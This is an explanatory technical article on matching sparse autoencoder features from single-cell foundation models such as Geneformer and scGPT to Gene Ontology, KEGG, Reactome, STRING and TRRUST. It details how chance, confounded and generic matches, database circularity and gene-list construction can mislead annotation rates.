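# Matching Neural Network Features to Gene Ontology and Pathway Databases, and the Risk of Spurious Matches

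## Features, gene sets and what it means to annotate a feature

Feature annotation is a way to interpret neural networks that work on biological data such as gene expression, protein sequences or DNA. An auxiliary network first splits the model's internal activity into thousands of components, called features. The researcher then lists the genes associated with each feature and looks them up in databases of known biology. These include Gene Ontology (biological processes and the genes involved in each), KEGG and Reactome (pathways), STRING (associations between proteins) and TRRUST (transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, and their targets). If a feature's genes overlap with those of a process more than expected by chance, the researcher names the feature after that process.

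Papers often report the share of features named this way and treat a high share as evidence that the model has learned biology. The strength of that evidence depends on where the features, gene lists and names come from.

### How a single-cell model reads a cell

A cell expresses a gene when it copies that gene's DNA into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in many individual cells, producing a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. A single-cell foundation model is a large network that learns from millions of these rows, without labels, and that researchers can then use for many tasks. Two of the best known, Geneformer and scGPT, are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and computes a representation of each token that draws on the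 others. In these two models, each token is a gene and the full sequence represents a cell.

The analogy with text is imperfect because, according to the survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*, genes have no natural order and each gene has an expression level that the model must take in together with the gene's identity. The two models handle this differently.

Geneformer converts a cell's expression values into a ranked list of genes. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, divide each gene's expression in a cell by that gene's median non-zero expression across the training collection, then sort the cell's genes from highest to lowest. The scaling lowers the rank of housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells express strongly, and raises the rank of genes such as transcription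 factors, whose levels are low but vary considerably between cell states. The model receives the sorted names of up to 4,096 genes from a vocabulary of 20,271 protein-coding genes. The list omits genes that the sequencing did not detect, and the model cannot recover the original expression values from the ranks, a limitation that the survey *General-purpose pre-trained large cellular models for single-cell transcriptomics* attributes to rank encoding in general. Chen and colleagues trained the network on about 104 million human cells, hiding 15% of the genes in each cell and having the network predict which gene belonged in each gap. Their largest model has 316 million parameters in 18 layers and represents each token by 1,152 numbers.

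scGPT keeps the quantity as an input. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, give each gene a token and supply its expression alongside, though not as a raw count. Within each cell they divide the non-zero values into bins that hold equal shares of the expressed genes. The top bin therefore always means "among the most strongly expressed genes in this cell", however deeply the laboratory sequenced it. The network converts the gene token and the bin number into vectors and adds them, together with a vector for experimental conditions. Cui and colleagues trained it on 33 million cells from healthy human tissue by hiding the values of some genes and having the network predict them from the rest.

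Geneformer learns to predict which gene is missing, and scGPT learns to predict how strongly a gene is expressed. Training rewards both networks for using some genes in a cell to predict others. One simple way to do that is to learn co-expression, the tendency of genes' expression levels to rise and fall together, whether or not one gene regulates another.

Each gene in the input has its own position in the network, and each layer computes a vector, called the activation, for each position. For the gene CDK1 in one particular cell, Geneformer's first layer produces 1,152 numbers, and each later layer revises them. The numbers depend on the gene and on the rest of the cell, so the same gene has somewhat different activations in two different cells. But the gene's identity has a large effect. Chen and colleagues found that Geneformer's vectors for the same gene were very similar, even across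 batches of cells from different laboratory procedures, while vectors for different genes were clearly separated. A feature that activates more strongly for CDK1 may do so partly because of the gene's identity and only partly because of the cell's state.

### From neurons to features

Experience with language models suggests that naming the 1,152 numbers one at a time would work badly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they are active in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis for the cause is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and stores them as directions in the space of activations (particular mixtures of many numbers) that are not quite at right angles. The concepts then interfere with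 each other somewhat, but this does little harm as long as only a few are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network whose purpose is to recover those directions. Researchers train it on stored activations of the large model, whose own weights stay fixed. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one for every layer of Geneformer and of scGPT, using a variety known as TopK. Let $x$ be the activation at one gene position, a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $\mu$ be the average activation over the training set. The SAE then computes

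$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \text{TopK}_k(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + \mu .$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$ with its offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, turns the $d$ numbers into $4d$ scores, one for each feature (4,608 for Geneformer). The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest scores, here 32, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with length 1, and adds the results to the average. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Only 32 of the 4,608 features, about 0.7%, can contribute at any one position, so training favours directions that are useful at many positions. Cunningham and colleagues used an older design with the same aim, which penalises the sum of the scores instead of limiting how many can be nonzero.

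The SAE is trained only on vectors, without gene or pathway names, so any biological meaning a feature has must already be in the model's activations or come from the person who interprets it.

The evidence that SAE features are better units than neurons comes mainly from language models. Cunningham and colleagues took 150 directions from each of several methods and scored how well a short description of each direction predicted its activity. SAE features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions and components from standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. The result may not carry over unchanged to models of cells, where the tokens are genes.

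A feature is a direction in the network's activations that is active on some inputs and inactive on most. In a TopK SAE, it is active at a gene position when its score is among the 32 largest there. Kendiukhov checked each feature on 100,000 held-out positions, roughly what 50 cells supply. A feature that was active at least once in this sample counts as an active feature ("alive" in Kendiukhov's terms), and the rest are dead. A few dead features did become active somewhere in the larger training set, so "dead" applies only to this sample. Dead features were rare in Geneformer, with 419 against 82,525 active features across all layers, and percentages of annotated features exclude them.

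Kendiukhov presents this atlas of features as the first systematic application of SAEs to single-cell foundation models. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) had already applied an SAE to Geneformer's representations of human bone marrow cells and used an automated analysis to attach Gene Ontology terms to its features. Kendiukhov also describes Geneformer as a next-token predictor trained on about 30 million cells. Chen and colleagues, who built the model, report that it was trained by masked prediction on 104 million cells, and give the figure of about 30 million for the original 2021 version.

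### One feature, from activation to label

For the Geneformer half of the atlas, Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, through the model and stored the activation at every gene position, about four million per layer. Chen and colleagues had excluded malignant cells and immortalised cell lines from Geneformer's training data, so the model was not trained on cells of this kind. Kendiukhov then trained an SAE with 4,608 features for each layer, using a million of these positions.

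Each position where feature 3717 of the first layer is active belongs to a gene in a cell, so Kendiukhov could average the feature's activation strength for each gene and rank the genes. The top 20 become the feature's gene list, which represents the feature from here on. CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK are prominent among them.

A cell biologist would recognise these four as genes of dividing cells, but the procedure relies on a statistical test instead. It compares the 20 genes with each term in the databases. A term is one entry (a process, a pathway, the targets of a transcription factor) together with the genes assigned to it. The test shows whether the list and the term share more genes than would be expected from random draws. For feature 3717, terms from Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and STRING passed. The feature appears in the atlas as "Cell cycle (G2/M)", the stage at which a cell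 that has copied its DNA prepares for and enters division.

A match is a pair of one feature and one term that passes the chosen significance threshold. In Geneformer's first layer, 2,702 features had 23,959 matches and averaged nearly nine each, so a short label like "Cell cycle (G2/M)" usually condenses a longer list of terms and involves some choice. The annotation rate is the share of active features that have at least one match, which for that layer is 2,702 out of 4,608, or 58.6%.

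A feature with a single borderline match raises this rate exactly as much as a feature with thirty strong ones. The rate also depends on the whole annotation procedure, so a longer gene list, a larger database or a laxer threshold can change it even when the model stays the same.

Not all labels are as easy to believe as that of feature 3717. Feature 1116, from the same layer, is strongest on ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1, and is labelled "B cell activation". But all the cells in the data were K562 cells, which derive from a myeloid leukaemia, not from B cells. The overlap with the database may still be real. JAK1 takes part in signalling in many kinds of cell, and the database term may just be where biologists recorded some of these genes together.

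### Biology as an answer key

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have a particular reason to like this procedure, because in language models they have little to check a label against. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from sample texts, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and the first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. This score measures how well a description fits the feature's behaviour, but not whether the feature corresponds to anything outside the model, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model ought to contain.

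Something like that list exists for cells. Biologists have spent decades working out which genes act together, and they compiled the results for their own purposes long before anyone used them to evaluate neural networks. Model builders were already using the lists for such evaluation before the SAE atlas. Cui and colleagues grouped genes by the similarity of their vectors in scGPT and tested the groups against Reactome. They found 15 pathways that a plain co-expression network also yielded and 22 that it did not, and presented the difference as showing that scGPT was better at capturing connections between genes.

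The databases record which genes belong together, not what a network computes, and this weakens the argument. A feature that reflects only co-expression can therefore match a pathway, and a feature that reflects real but unrecorded biology will not match one.

### Three ways a match can mislead

A chance match comes from random overlap alone. Suppose a feature's list contains 20 unrelated genes out of a possible 20,000, and two of them happen to belong to a 30-gene term for the development of the eye lens. The probability of an overlap at least that large is about 4 in 10,000 for any one random list. Among 4,608 random lists, about two would overlap that much with this term alone, and the databases hold thousands of terms. Researchers correct for the number of tests to keep such matches to a small share of the total.

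In a confounded match, the overlap is real but has a different cause from the one claimed. Suppose a feature responds only to high expression. Its gene list would include many genes for ribosomal proteins, which most cells express in large amounts, so the test would return "translation", the process by which ribosomes make proteins. The match would recur in new data, but the feature would still track only expression level, and the claim that the model represents translation would be wrong.

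A match can also be real, and for the right reason, but uninformative. Suppose that 17 of a feature's 20 genes belong to a term like "cellular metabolic process", to which the database assigns 8,000 of the 20,000 genes. A random list of 20 genes would contain about eight of them, so 17 is well above what chance would predict. But the label hardly narrows down what the feature responds to, and hundreds of different features could match it. Generic matches like this count the same in an annotation rate as specific ones like "Cell cycle (G2/M)".

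The usual remedy for spurious matches, a stricter significance threshold, mainly removes chance matches. Confounded and generic matches can easily pass it because the overlap behind them is real, and some will be among the most significant results in the table.

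## What the five databases record

The meaning of a real overlap depends on why the database groups those genes together. In Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome, curators group genes that share a role in the cell. STRING and TRRUST contain only pairs of proteins or genes, so a researcher must decide how to turn the pairs into groups before comparing a gene list with them.

### Gene Ontology

Gene Ontology (GO) consists of terms and of annotations that each link one gene product (usually a protein) to one term. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes three separate branches of terms. A molecular function is an action that a single gene product or complex performs, such as binding DNA to control transcription. A cellular component is a place where gene products act, such as the mitochondrion. A biological process is a programme of many steps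 that usually requires several gene products, such as DNA replication. The July 2025 release contains 39,906 terms, of which 25,699 are biological processes. Kendiukhov used only the process branch for the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features. A match with a process means that the genes contribute to the same outcome, possibly in very different ways.

The terms form a directed graph, in which each term points to one or more broader terms. A link means either "is a subtype of" or "is part of". A gene that belongs to a term also belongs to every broader term above it. For example, a gene in "G2/M transition of mitotic cell cycle" also belongs to "cell cycle" and to the root, which contains every gene in the branch. Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues (2024) point out in *The STRING database in 2025* that an ontology built this way has many small terms and few large ones.

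The graph also inflates the number of matches. Twenty genes that have one thing in common can match a chain of terms, from narrow to broad. Some of the nearly nine matches per annotated feature in Geneformer's first layer are probably the same finding at different levels of breadth. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the large number of similar terms in the results is one of the most common concerns among people who use GO for this kind of analysis.

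Each annotation has an evidence code that shows its basis. Curators draw some annotations from experimental papers. Excluding plain protein binding, GO has 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, across all species, from more than 185,000 papers. IBA ("inferred from biological ancestor") marks annotations that curators derive from a family tree of related genes. If experiments show that related yeast and fly proteins share a function, a curator may conclude that their common ancestor had it and assign it to the related human protein too. IEA marks annotations that software infers. Experts review many of the software's rules, but not each result.

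Inferred annotations can greatly outnumber experimental ones. GO has about 108,000 annotations for genes whose RNA does not encode a protein. About 13,000 of these rest on direct experimental evidence, and software inferred about 90,000. An overlap test weights them all equally unless the researcher first filters them by evidence code.

The choice of annotations can change the result considerably. The GO team has compiled a reviewed set for human genes from the family-tree annotations alone. Aleksander and colleagues report that analyses with this set return far fewer terms than analyses with all human annotations, and still find the relevant ones. The drop in the number of terms is a count, but the claim that the relevant ones are still found is the team's judgment of its own product.

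### Pathways in KEGG and Reactome

Each entry in KEGG's pathway collection is a map, a diagram of molecules and the reactions or interactions between them. The review *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence* describes the maps as hand-drawn and as a union of pathways that experiments established in several organisms. Kanehisa, Furumichi and colleagues (2025), in *KEGG: biological systems database as a model of the real world*, explain that each box on a map is a generic gene identifier, which links the corresponding genes of different species to the map. Software then produces the human version by filling in human genes, so the list of human genes that a feature matches is partly computed.

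KEGG currently lists 588 maps, not all of which apply to humans. Some of the human maps depict diseases, such as Alzheimer disease. These maps also include ordinary cellular machinery that each disease affects, so a feature can be labeled with a disease it has nothing to do with.

Reactome's curators annotate only one species, humans. The basic unit is the reaction, such as one protein binding or modifying another. Reactions make up pathways, such as "Interleukin-15 signaling", and pathways sit inside broader ones, up to "superpathways" such as "immune system". *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 94, from September 2025, has 16,002 reactions in 2,825 pathways under 29 superpathways. A further superpathway covers disease, including viral infections such as influenza and HIV. As in GO, one group of genes can match at several levels of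 the hierarchy.

Reactome's curators select a small set of authoritative papers that reflect the expert consensus, rather than trying to cover all the relevant literature, and external reviewers check the result. This makes individual entries more reliable but reduces coverage. Ragueneau and colleagues state that Reactome captures only a fraction of human molecular physiology. It includes 11,630 human gene products, somewhat over half of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. A feature that responds mainly to the remaining genes is unlikely to have a Reactome match, whatever the model has learned.

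Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, distinguish a pathway, which includes the interactions between its genes, from a gene set, which is only a list. An over-representation test uses only the list. Suppose a KEGG map shows that protein A activates B, which blocks C. A feature whose gene list contains A, B and C matches the map equally well whether the model represents these relations correctly, backwards or not at all. A match with a signalling pathway is therefore evidence about which genes the feature groups together, but not about whether the model represents how they interact.

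Mubeen and colleagues also note that databases may draw the boundaries of a pathway arbitrarily. No natural boundary separates the genes for cell division from those for DNA repair, so three teams of curators can reasonably produce three different lists. For this reason, they regard the choice of database as one of the strongest influences on the outcome.

### Pairs in STRING and TRRUST

An entry in STRING is a pair of proteins with a score between 0 and 1. Szklarczyk and colleagues call the link a functional association, meaning that both proteins contribute to a common function. The proteins need not touch, and they may work against each other in the same process. The score is the estimated probability that the association is real. It does not measure how strong or direct the association is.

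The evidence comes from seven channels. Three use only genomes: whether the two genes are neighbours on the chromosome, whether they have fused into one gene in some species, and whether species tend to have both genes or neither. The other four are laboratory experiments, curated databases, co-expression, and text mining, which measures how often papers mention the two proteins together. The developers convert each kind of evidence into a probability using pairs of proteins whose KEGG pathway membership is already known.

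They then combine the channels as if these were largely independent. Leaving aside a correction for chance, two channels that each give a probability of 0.5 combine to

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.5) = 0.75 .$$

The combined score is too high if the text-mining and experimental channels draw on the same study. Text mining may pick up the paper that reports an experiment already counted in the experimental channel.

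The user decides how high a STRING score must be for a pair to count. Among recent medical studies, *APOE3 Christchurch is associated with sphingolipids recycling and glial lipid remodeling* uses a cut-off of 0.70, and *Identification of novel plasma proteomic biomarkers of Dupuytren disease* uses 0.40. The lower cut-off admits many more pairs, so "a match with STRING" is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off.

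TRRUST's pairs of transcription factors and targets come from the published literature. Unlike most links in STRING, they have a direction, from regulator to target. Kendiukhov cautions that TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships. A pair is usually missing because nobody has studied it or the compilers missed the paper, so a feature that doesn't match TRRUST may still reflect regulation.

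Kendiukhov ran the same over-representation test against all five databases. The test compares two groups of genes, so when a database records pairs, someone must first build a group from them. With TRRUST, the obvious way is to collect all the recorded targets of one transcription factor. The test then checks whether the feature's list contains unusually many of those targets. The factor itself need not be on the list.

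A database match is easy to over-interpret. Feature 3607 in Geneformer's first layer activates most strongly on RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, and TRRUST is among the databases it matched. E2F1 is a transcription factor, and cells use the other four genes to copy and repair DNA. This match is expected from a model that has learned which genes E2F1 controls. But dividing cells express these genes together, and a model that had learned only this would produce the same match.

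STRING can be used in three ways, which suit different questions. The first is to collect all the partners of a single protein and test them as a group. The second is to count the links within the feature's own list. Twenty genes form 190 pairs, so if 1% of all protein pairs have a link, a random list would contain about two. A list with 30 links is clearly unusual, but this only shows that the proteins are well connected and doesn't provide a name. Proteins with very many partners can also inflate the count. A protein linked to a tenth of all the others would add about two links to almost any list of 20. The third is to use STRING's own clusters, which divide the whole network, as gene sets. STRING's naming tool describes a cluster by running an enrichment analysis on it, mainly against GO processes, so the cluster's name may itself come from GO.

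### Shared evidence and circularity

Feature 3717, the cell-division feature, matched terms from GO, KEGG, Reactome and STRING, but these databases are not independent. STRING's curated channel imports associations from KEGG, Reactome and GO's list of protein complexes, and gives them all a uniformly high score. The curators of GO, KEGG and Reactome read much of the same literature. The cell-division label is very likely right, because several decades of experiments support it, but the agreement among the databases adds much less confidence than four independent matches would.

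Circularity is a more serious problem when the evidence for an entry resembles the model's training data. Geneformer and scGPT learn from gene expression data, which is also the source of STRING's co-expression channel. For version 12.5, Szklarczyk and colleagues used a neural network method to add co-expression links derived from single-cell data in the public CELLxGENE collection. scGPT's training cells came from the same collection. If an scGPT feature matches STRING because of these links, both sides of the match come from neural networks applied to the same kind of data, including some of the same cells. The match confirms that the genes are co-expressed but provides no independent evidence that their proteins work together.

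STRING lets users switch off individual channels and recomputes the scores, so a researcher can repeat the annotation without co-expression and see which matches remain. Co-expression can still affect the scores through the text-mining channel, because papers often report that two genes' expression levels rise and fall together.

Matching protein sequence models to GO raises a similar problem. Some software assigns GO terms by recognising families and domains in the sequence. A model that has learned to recognise a protein family can therefore match that family's GO term, even if nobody has tested the function of those particular proteins.

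Aleksander and colleagues describe rBio, a conversational model of cell biology from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose training uses GO to reward answers that agree with established facts. Matches between GO and the features of such a model would partly reflect that training. Geneformer and scGPT were not trained this way, and for them circularity comes through expression data.

### Well-studied genes

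Curators can record only what someone has studied. Aleksander and colleagues report that 68% of human protein-coding genes have a GO annotation from direct experiments. Inference from related genes raises coverage to 84% in the latest version of the reviewed human set, but only 47% of genes have annotations in all three branches. Genes with an important role in cancer may have dozens of terms each.

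This affects which features can match. Two features might each pick out 20 genes that work together. If the first feature's genes are well studied and each belongs to a hundred terms, that feature has many chances to match, including to terms that have little to do with what unites its genes. If most of the second feature's genes have no annotation, it will probably count as unannotated. The outcomes differ because researchers have studied the first group more, and the model may have learned both groups equally well.

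STRING has the same bias, because text mining and experiments both produce more evidence for proteins that many laboratories study. Szklarczyk and colleagues describe the co-expression channel as free from study bias, since it uses raw measurements of all genes instead of curated findings. This is largely true, although researchers still choose which tissues to measure. But for anyone annotating a single-cell model, the channel least affected by study bias is also the one most exposed to circularity.

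### Why the release matters

All of these databases change, some of them a great deal. Between the GO releases of November 2022 and July 2025, the curators added 768 terms and removed 4,173. Of the removed terms, 2,600 were biological processes, about 9% of that branch. Many of the removed terms were redundant or imprecise, or described something that the curators no longer classify as a process. For example, they removed "DNA methylation on cytosine" because it duplicated a molecular function, and moved many of its genes to a more informative term about the formation of heterochromatin (tightly packed DNA). A feature labeled with the old term would need a new label, and a feature that had matched only a removed term might lose its annotation.

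Other changes are less visible. KEGG's *Current Statistics* (2024) lists 571 pathway maps in April 2024, and the number has grown by only 17 since. Over the same period the number of generic gene identifiers rose from 26,727 to 28,598, and new identifiers can change which genes belong to an existing map. Reactome's curators searched their references for retracted papers and found 62. They reviewed the 90 reactions that cited them, revised 66 and removed 18. Ragueneau and colleagues consider this a remarkably low number for a database of some 16,000 reactions, which seems right. These corrections will rarely alter a label, but some older matches rested on withdrawn findings.

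It is hard to predict how a new release will change an annotation rate. More annotations give each feature more chances to match. Removing small or redundant terms takes some chances away, but it also reduces the number of tests, which makes the correction for multiple testing less severe. Two models are comparable only if the researcher annotated both with the same releases. Aleksander and colleagues ask users to always cite the release, and GO archives old releases, so a later reader can rerun an analysis with the original terms.

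### Measuring how specific a term is

Information content measures how specific a term is, so it separates generic terms like "cellular metabolic process" from narrow ones like the 30-gene term for lens development. Let $n(t)$ be the number of genes that belong to term $t$, including those of all the narrower terms below it, and let $N$ be the number of genes with any annotation in that branch. The information content of the term is

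$$\mathrm{IC}(t) = -\log_2 \frac{n(t)}{N} .$$

The root of the branch contains every gene and has an information content of 0 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of genes that belong to the term. With 20,000 annotated genes, a metabolic term with 8,000 genes has 1.3 bits and the lens term has 9.4. A broader term contains all the genes of the narrower terms below it, so information content never decreases down the graph. A researcher might require at least 5 bits, which in this example excludes every term with more than 625 genes, and count the features that still have a match.

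The same formula gives the information content of a KEGG map, a Reactome pathway or the set of targets of one transcription factor. It does not apply to a count of STRING links within a list, because there is no term to measure.

The measure depends on how complete the annotations are. Suppose 300 genes take part in some process but biologists have identified only 30 of them. The term has 9.4 bits today and would have 6.1 with complete knowledge, so 3.3 bits of its apparent specificity come from missing annotations. Its value also changes between releases as curators add genes. Information content describes only the term, not how well the term fits a set of genes. Two genes out of 20 can be enough for a match with the lens term, and a high value does not make "lens development" a good description of the other 18.

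## From a feature to a list of genes

Every database comparison needs a list or ranking of genes, but an SAE provides only activations. The researcher has to choose how to derive one from the activations, and different methods can yield different genes, and therefore different labels, for the same feature.

The starting point for a gene list depends on where in the model the researcher attaches the SAE. In the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, each activation belongs to one gene in one cell (in protein and DNA models, it belongs to a residue or a base). Other studies train SAEs on cell embeddings, which summarise each cell as a single vector. Features from these SAEs activate on cells, so finding their genes takes an extra step.

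### A fixed number of top genes

The simplest method is the one Kendiukhov used for the atlas, which keeps the 20 genes with the highest average activation.

Every list has the same number of genes, which makes features easy to compare, but that number is a convention. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses 15 genes per feature for the same two models. It also weights the averages by the magnitude of the feature's decoder vector, but this cannot change the order of a feature's genes because they all get the same weight.

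Listing the top 20 genes for every feature works poorly for some features. If a feature responds to a single gene, the other 19 genes on its list are ones on which it is barely active. If it responds about equally to 300 genes, which 20 are listed depends on small differences in activation.

### Genes that appear in few cells

Ranking genes by a feature's average strength can place rare genes too high, because an average over few observations is unreliable. Suppose a feature has strength 5 whenever it is active. If 1,000 genes each appear in only one cell, and the feature is active on a random 1% of them, about ten will have an average of 5. A common gene that appears in 1,000 cells, with the feature active on it in half of them, has a much stronger connection to the feature but an average of only 2.5. The ten rare genes rank above it and fill half of a 20-gene list.

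Averaging only over the positions where the feature is active makes this worse, because a gene with one strong activation in 1,000 cells would outrank a gene with 900 slightly weaker ones.

The problem is likely to arise in practice. The 2,000 K562 cells used for the Geneformer atlas averaged 2,028 detected genes each, about a tenth of the model's vocabulary. Some genes appear in nearly every cell, so many others must appear in very few. Kendiukhov describes the method without mentioning a minimum number of cells per gene.

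One remedy is to require a minimum number of cells, such as 20. Another is to pull uncertain averages towards zero by adding a constant to the number of observations. With a constant of 20, the rare genes in the example drop from 5 to 5/21, or 0.24, while the common gene falls from 2.5 to 2.45. Either remedy can exclude or lower the rank of a gene that is active only in a rare cell type, even though that gene may be exactly what the feature detects.

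### Adapting the length to the feature

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a blog post about another single-cell transformer, replaces the fixed cut with a count calculated for each feature. If $F_{ij}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4} .$$

If a feature has activation $a$ on one gene and zero on the rest, the numerator and denominator are both $a^4$, so the ratio is 1. If it has activation $a$ on each of 100 genes, the numerator is $(100a^2)^2 = 10{,}000a^4$ and the denominator is $100a^4$, so the ratio is 100. The strength $a$ cancels, so the ratio depends only on the shape of the distribution. The researcher rounds the ratio and takes that many of the top genes.

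The 5,120 features in the AIDO.Cell experiment had a median of about 25 genes, close to the usual fixed cutoff, but individual features ranged from one gene to thousands.

The two cuts can give the same feature different labels. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 8 on four genes for ribosome assembly, 2 on 16 mitochondrial genes, and zero elsewhere. A fixed cut of 20 genes gives a list that is four-fifths mitochondrial, so the strongest match would probably be a mitochondrial term. The participation ratio is $320^2/16{,}640$, or about 6, which gives a list with all four ribosome genes and only two mitochondrial ones, so a ribosome label is more likely. Neither label is an error, because the feature is most active on the ribosome genes but is active on more mitochondrial genes.

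The participation ratio can also mislead, because its fourth power gives a lot of influence to the largest values, which may be the noisy averages of rare genes. For example, a feature with activation 2 on 25 genes has a ratio of 25. If one more gene appears in a single cell and has activation 10, the ratio falls to just under 4. The list then consists of the rare gene and three of the original 25, chosen arbitrarily because they are tied.

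A faint background has the opposite effect. If a feature has activation 5 on 20 genes and 0.5 on 10,000 others, the ratio is about 686, and background genes make up nearly all of the list.

The length of a gene list also affects whether it matches a database term. A single gene can hardly overlap significantly with any term, whereas in a list of thousands even a slight excess of genes from a broad term can be significant. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* (2026), which describes the same kind of experiment on AIDO.Cell, reports that about 64% of the features matched a Gene Ontology term, but interpreting that figure requires a baseline.

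### Comparing cells with high and low activation

An earlier approach started from whole cells. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) worked mainly with multiDGD, a model that represents each bone marrow cell by 20 numbers and predicts its gene expression from them. The study trained an SAE with 10,000 features on these representations. Of those features, 5,318 were active, with about 186 active in an average cell.

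To find a feature's genes, the pipeline compared the top 1% of cells by activation with up to 1,000 cells in which the feature was zero. It compared the expression the model predicted for each gene in the two groups, which is called differential expression analysis. The pipeline listed genes with a corrected p-value below $10^{-5}$ and at least a twofold difference in expression. If no gene qualified, it relaxed the p-value threshold to 0.05 and dropped the twofold requirement.

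The pipeline found Gene Ontology terms for 82% of the active multiDGD features and for 75% of those from an equivalent SAE on Geneformer's cell embeddings. The multiDGD features averaged 95.5 terms each, and some broad terms for immune response and signalling appeared on more than 2,500 features. Using predicted expression may have contributed to the high number. Predictions lack the counting noise of real measurements, so even small differences between groups can look highly significant.

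The comparison also picks up every other difference between the two groups. If a feature is active only in monocytes, the low group will be mostly cells of other types. The list will then contain genes typical of monocytes, even if the feature responds to only a few of those genes.

The study also tested SAEs on simulated data, where the hidden variables that generated the gene counts were known. The features recovered the counts and the variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but no single feature represented the original variables further back in the simulation. Standard methods such as principal component analysis recovered the known variables about as well. According to the study, features that track individual observed quantities may be so common that they make underlying causes hard to identify. In a model of cells, such a feature would track a single gene, so a pathway label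 would be misleading.

### Changing one gene at a time

A researcher can also intervene on the input instead of comparing groups. Claye, Marschall and colleagues did this in *Discovering interpretable biological concepts in single-cell RNA-seq foundation models* (2025). They worked with SAE features, which they call concepts, from the cell embeddings of scGPT and of scVI, a smaller model with a different design.

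For each feature, they take the ten cells in which it is most active. For each of these they find three counterfactual cells, the most similar ones in which the feature is zero, where similarity means distance between the model's embeddings. They then replace the expression of one gene in the active cell with its value in the counterfactual cell, run the model again and record how far the feature's activation falls. If $z(x)$ is the feature's activation for cell $x$, the score of gene $l$ is

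$$a_l = z(x^{p}) - z\!\left(x^{p}_{\,l \leftarrow c}\right),$$

where $x^p$ is the active cell and $x^{p}_{\,l \leftarrow c}$ is the same cell with gene $l$ taken from the counterfactual. If the activation falls from 4.0 to 3.1, the gene scores 0.9. The final score is the average over all 30 pairs of cells, and Claye and colleagues discard genes that score below 0.05.

Because the two cells are similar, comparing them removes most of what they have in common. If a monocyte feature is inactive in some monocytes, its counterfactual is likely to be one of them, and general monocyte genes then matter less.

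Claye and colleagues compared attribution with differential expression by replacing genes cumulatively from the top of each ranking. The activation fell faster with the attribution ranking, which shows that the two methods rank genes differently and that attribution scores still work when several genes change at once. But the comparison favors attribution, because it measures the same effect on the activation that attribution uses to select genes.

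Some of the resulting lists are easy to recognise. One scGPT feature has SPRR2A, SPRR1A, SPRR1B and KRT13 among its top ten genes. An immunologist read the list as the final maturation of skin-like tissue, and the automated label was "keratinocyte differentiation". For other features, the two readings differed. The immunologist took one scVI feature to represent plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a type of immune cell, but the automated label was "positive regulation of immune response". Gene Ontology's process branch has no terms for cell types themselves, so a feature that identifies a cell type is labelled with the nearest process, even when the gene list is good.

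Changing one gene at a time can miss important genes. If either of two genes is enough to keep a feature active, replacing just one has no effect and both score zero. A gene that happens to have the same expression in the active cell and its counterfactual also scores zero, however much the feature depends on it. The altered cell may have a combination of expression values that never occurs in nature, so the model may not respond to it as it would to a real cell. The method also requires many runs of the model, up to 36,000 for one scGPT feature with 1,200 input genes and 30 pairs of cells.

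### Ranking all the genes

Any cutoff discards information about the genes below it. Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) avoids this by using a ranking of all the genes. For each term, it measures whether the term's genes are concentrated near one end of the ranking.

The calculation goes down the ranking and keeps a running total, which rises at each gene that belongs to the term and falls at each gene that does not. Let $r_j$ be the score of the gene at rank $j$, $N$ the number of genes and $n$ the number in term $t$. After $i$ genes, the total is

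$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i,\; j \in t} |r_j|}{\sum_{j \in t} |r_j|} \; - \; \frac{\#\{j \le i,\; j \notin t\}}{N - n} .$$

The enrichment score is the value of $S_i$ furthest from zero. The total reaches 1 before it falls if all the term's genes are at the top, and stays near zero if they are spread evenly. To judge significance, the method compares the score with scores from random permutations.

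The ranking can come from any score. To interpret a model of breast tumour samples, Zheng and Bryson (2026), in *TwinPurify*, correlate each dimension of the model's embedding with the expression of every gene across the samples. They then rank the genes by correlation and run GSEA on Gene Ontology processes with 15 to 500 genes. The same procedure works for an SAE feature, using its activation in each cell instead of the embedding dimension.

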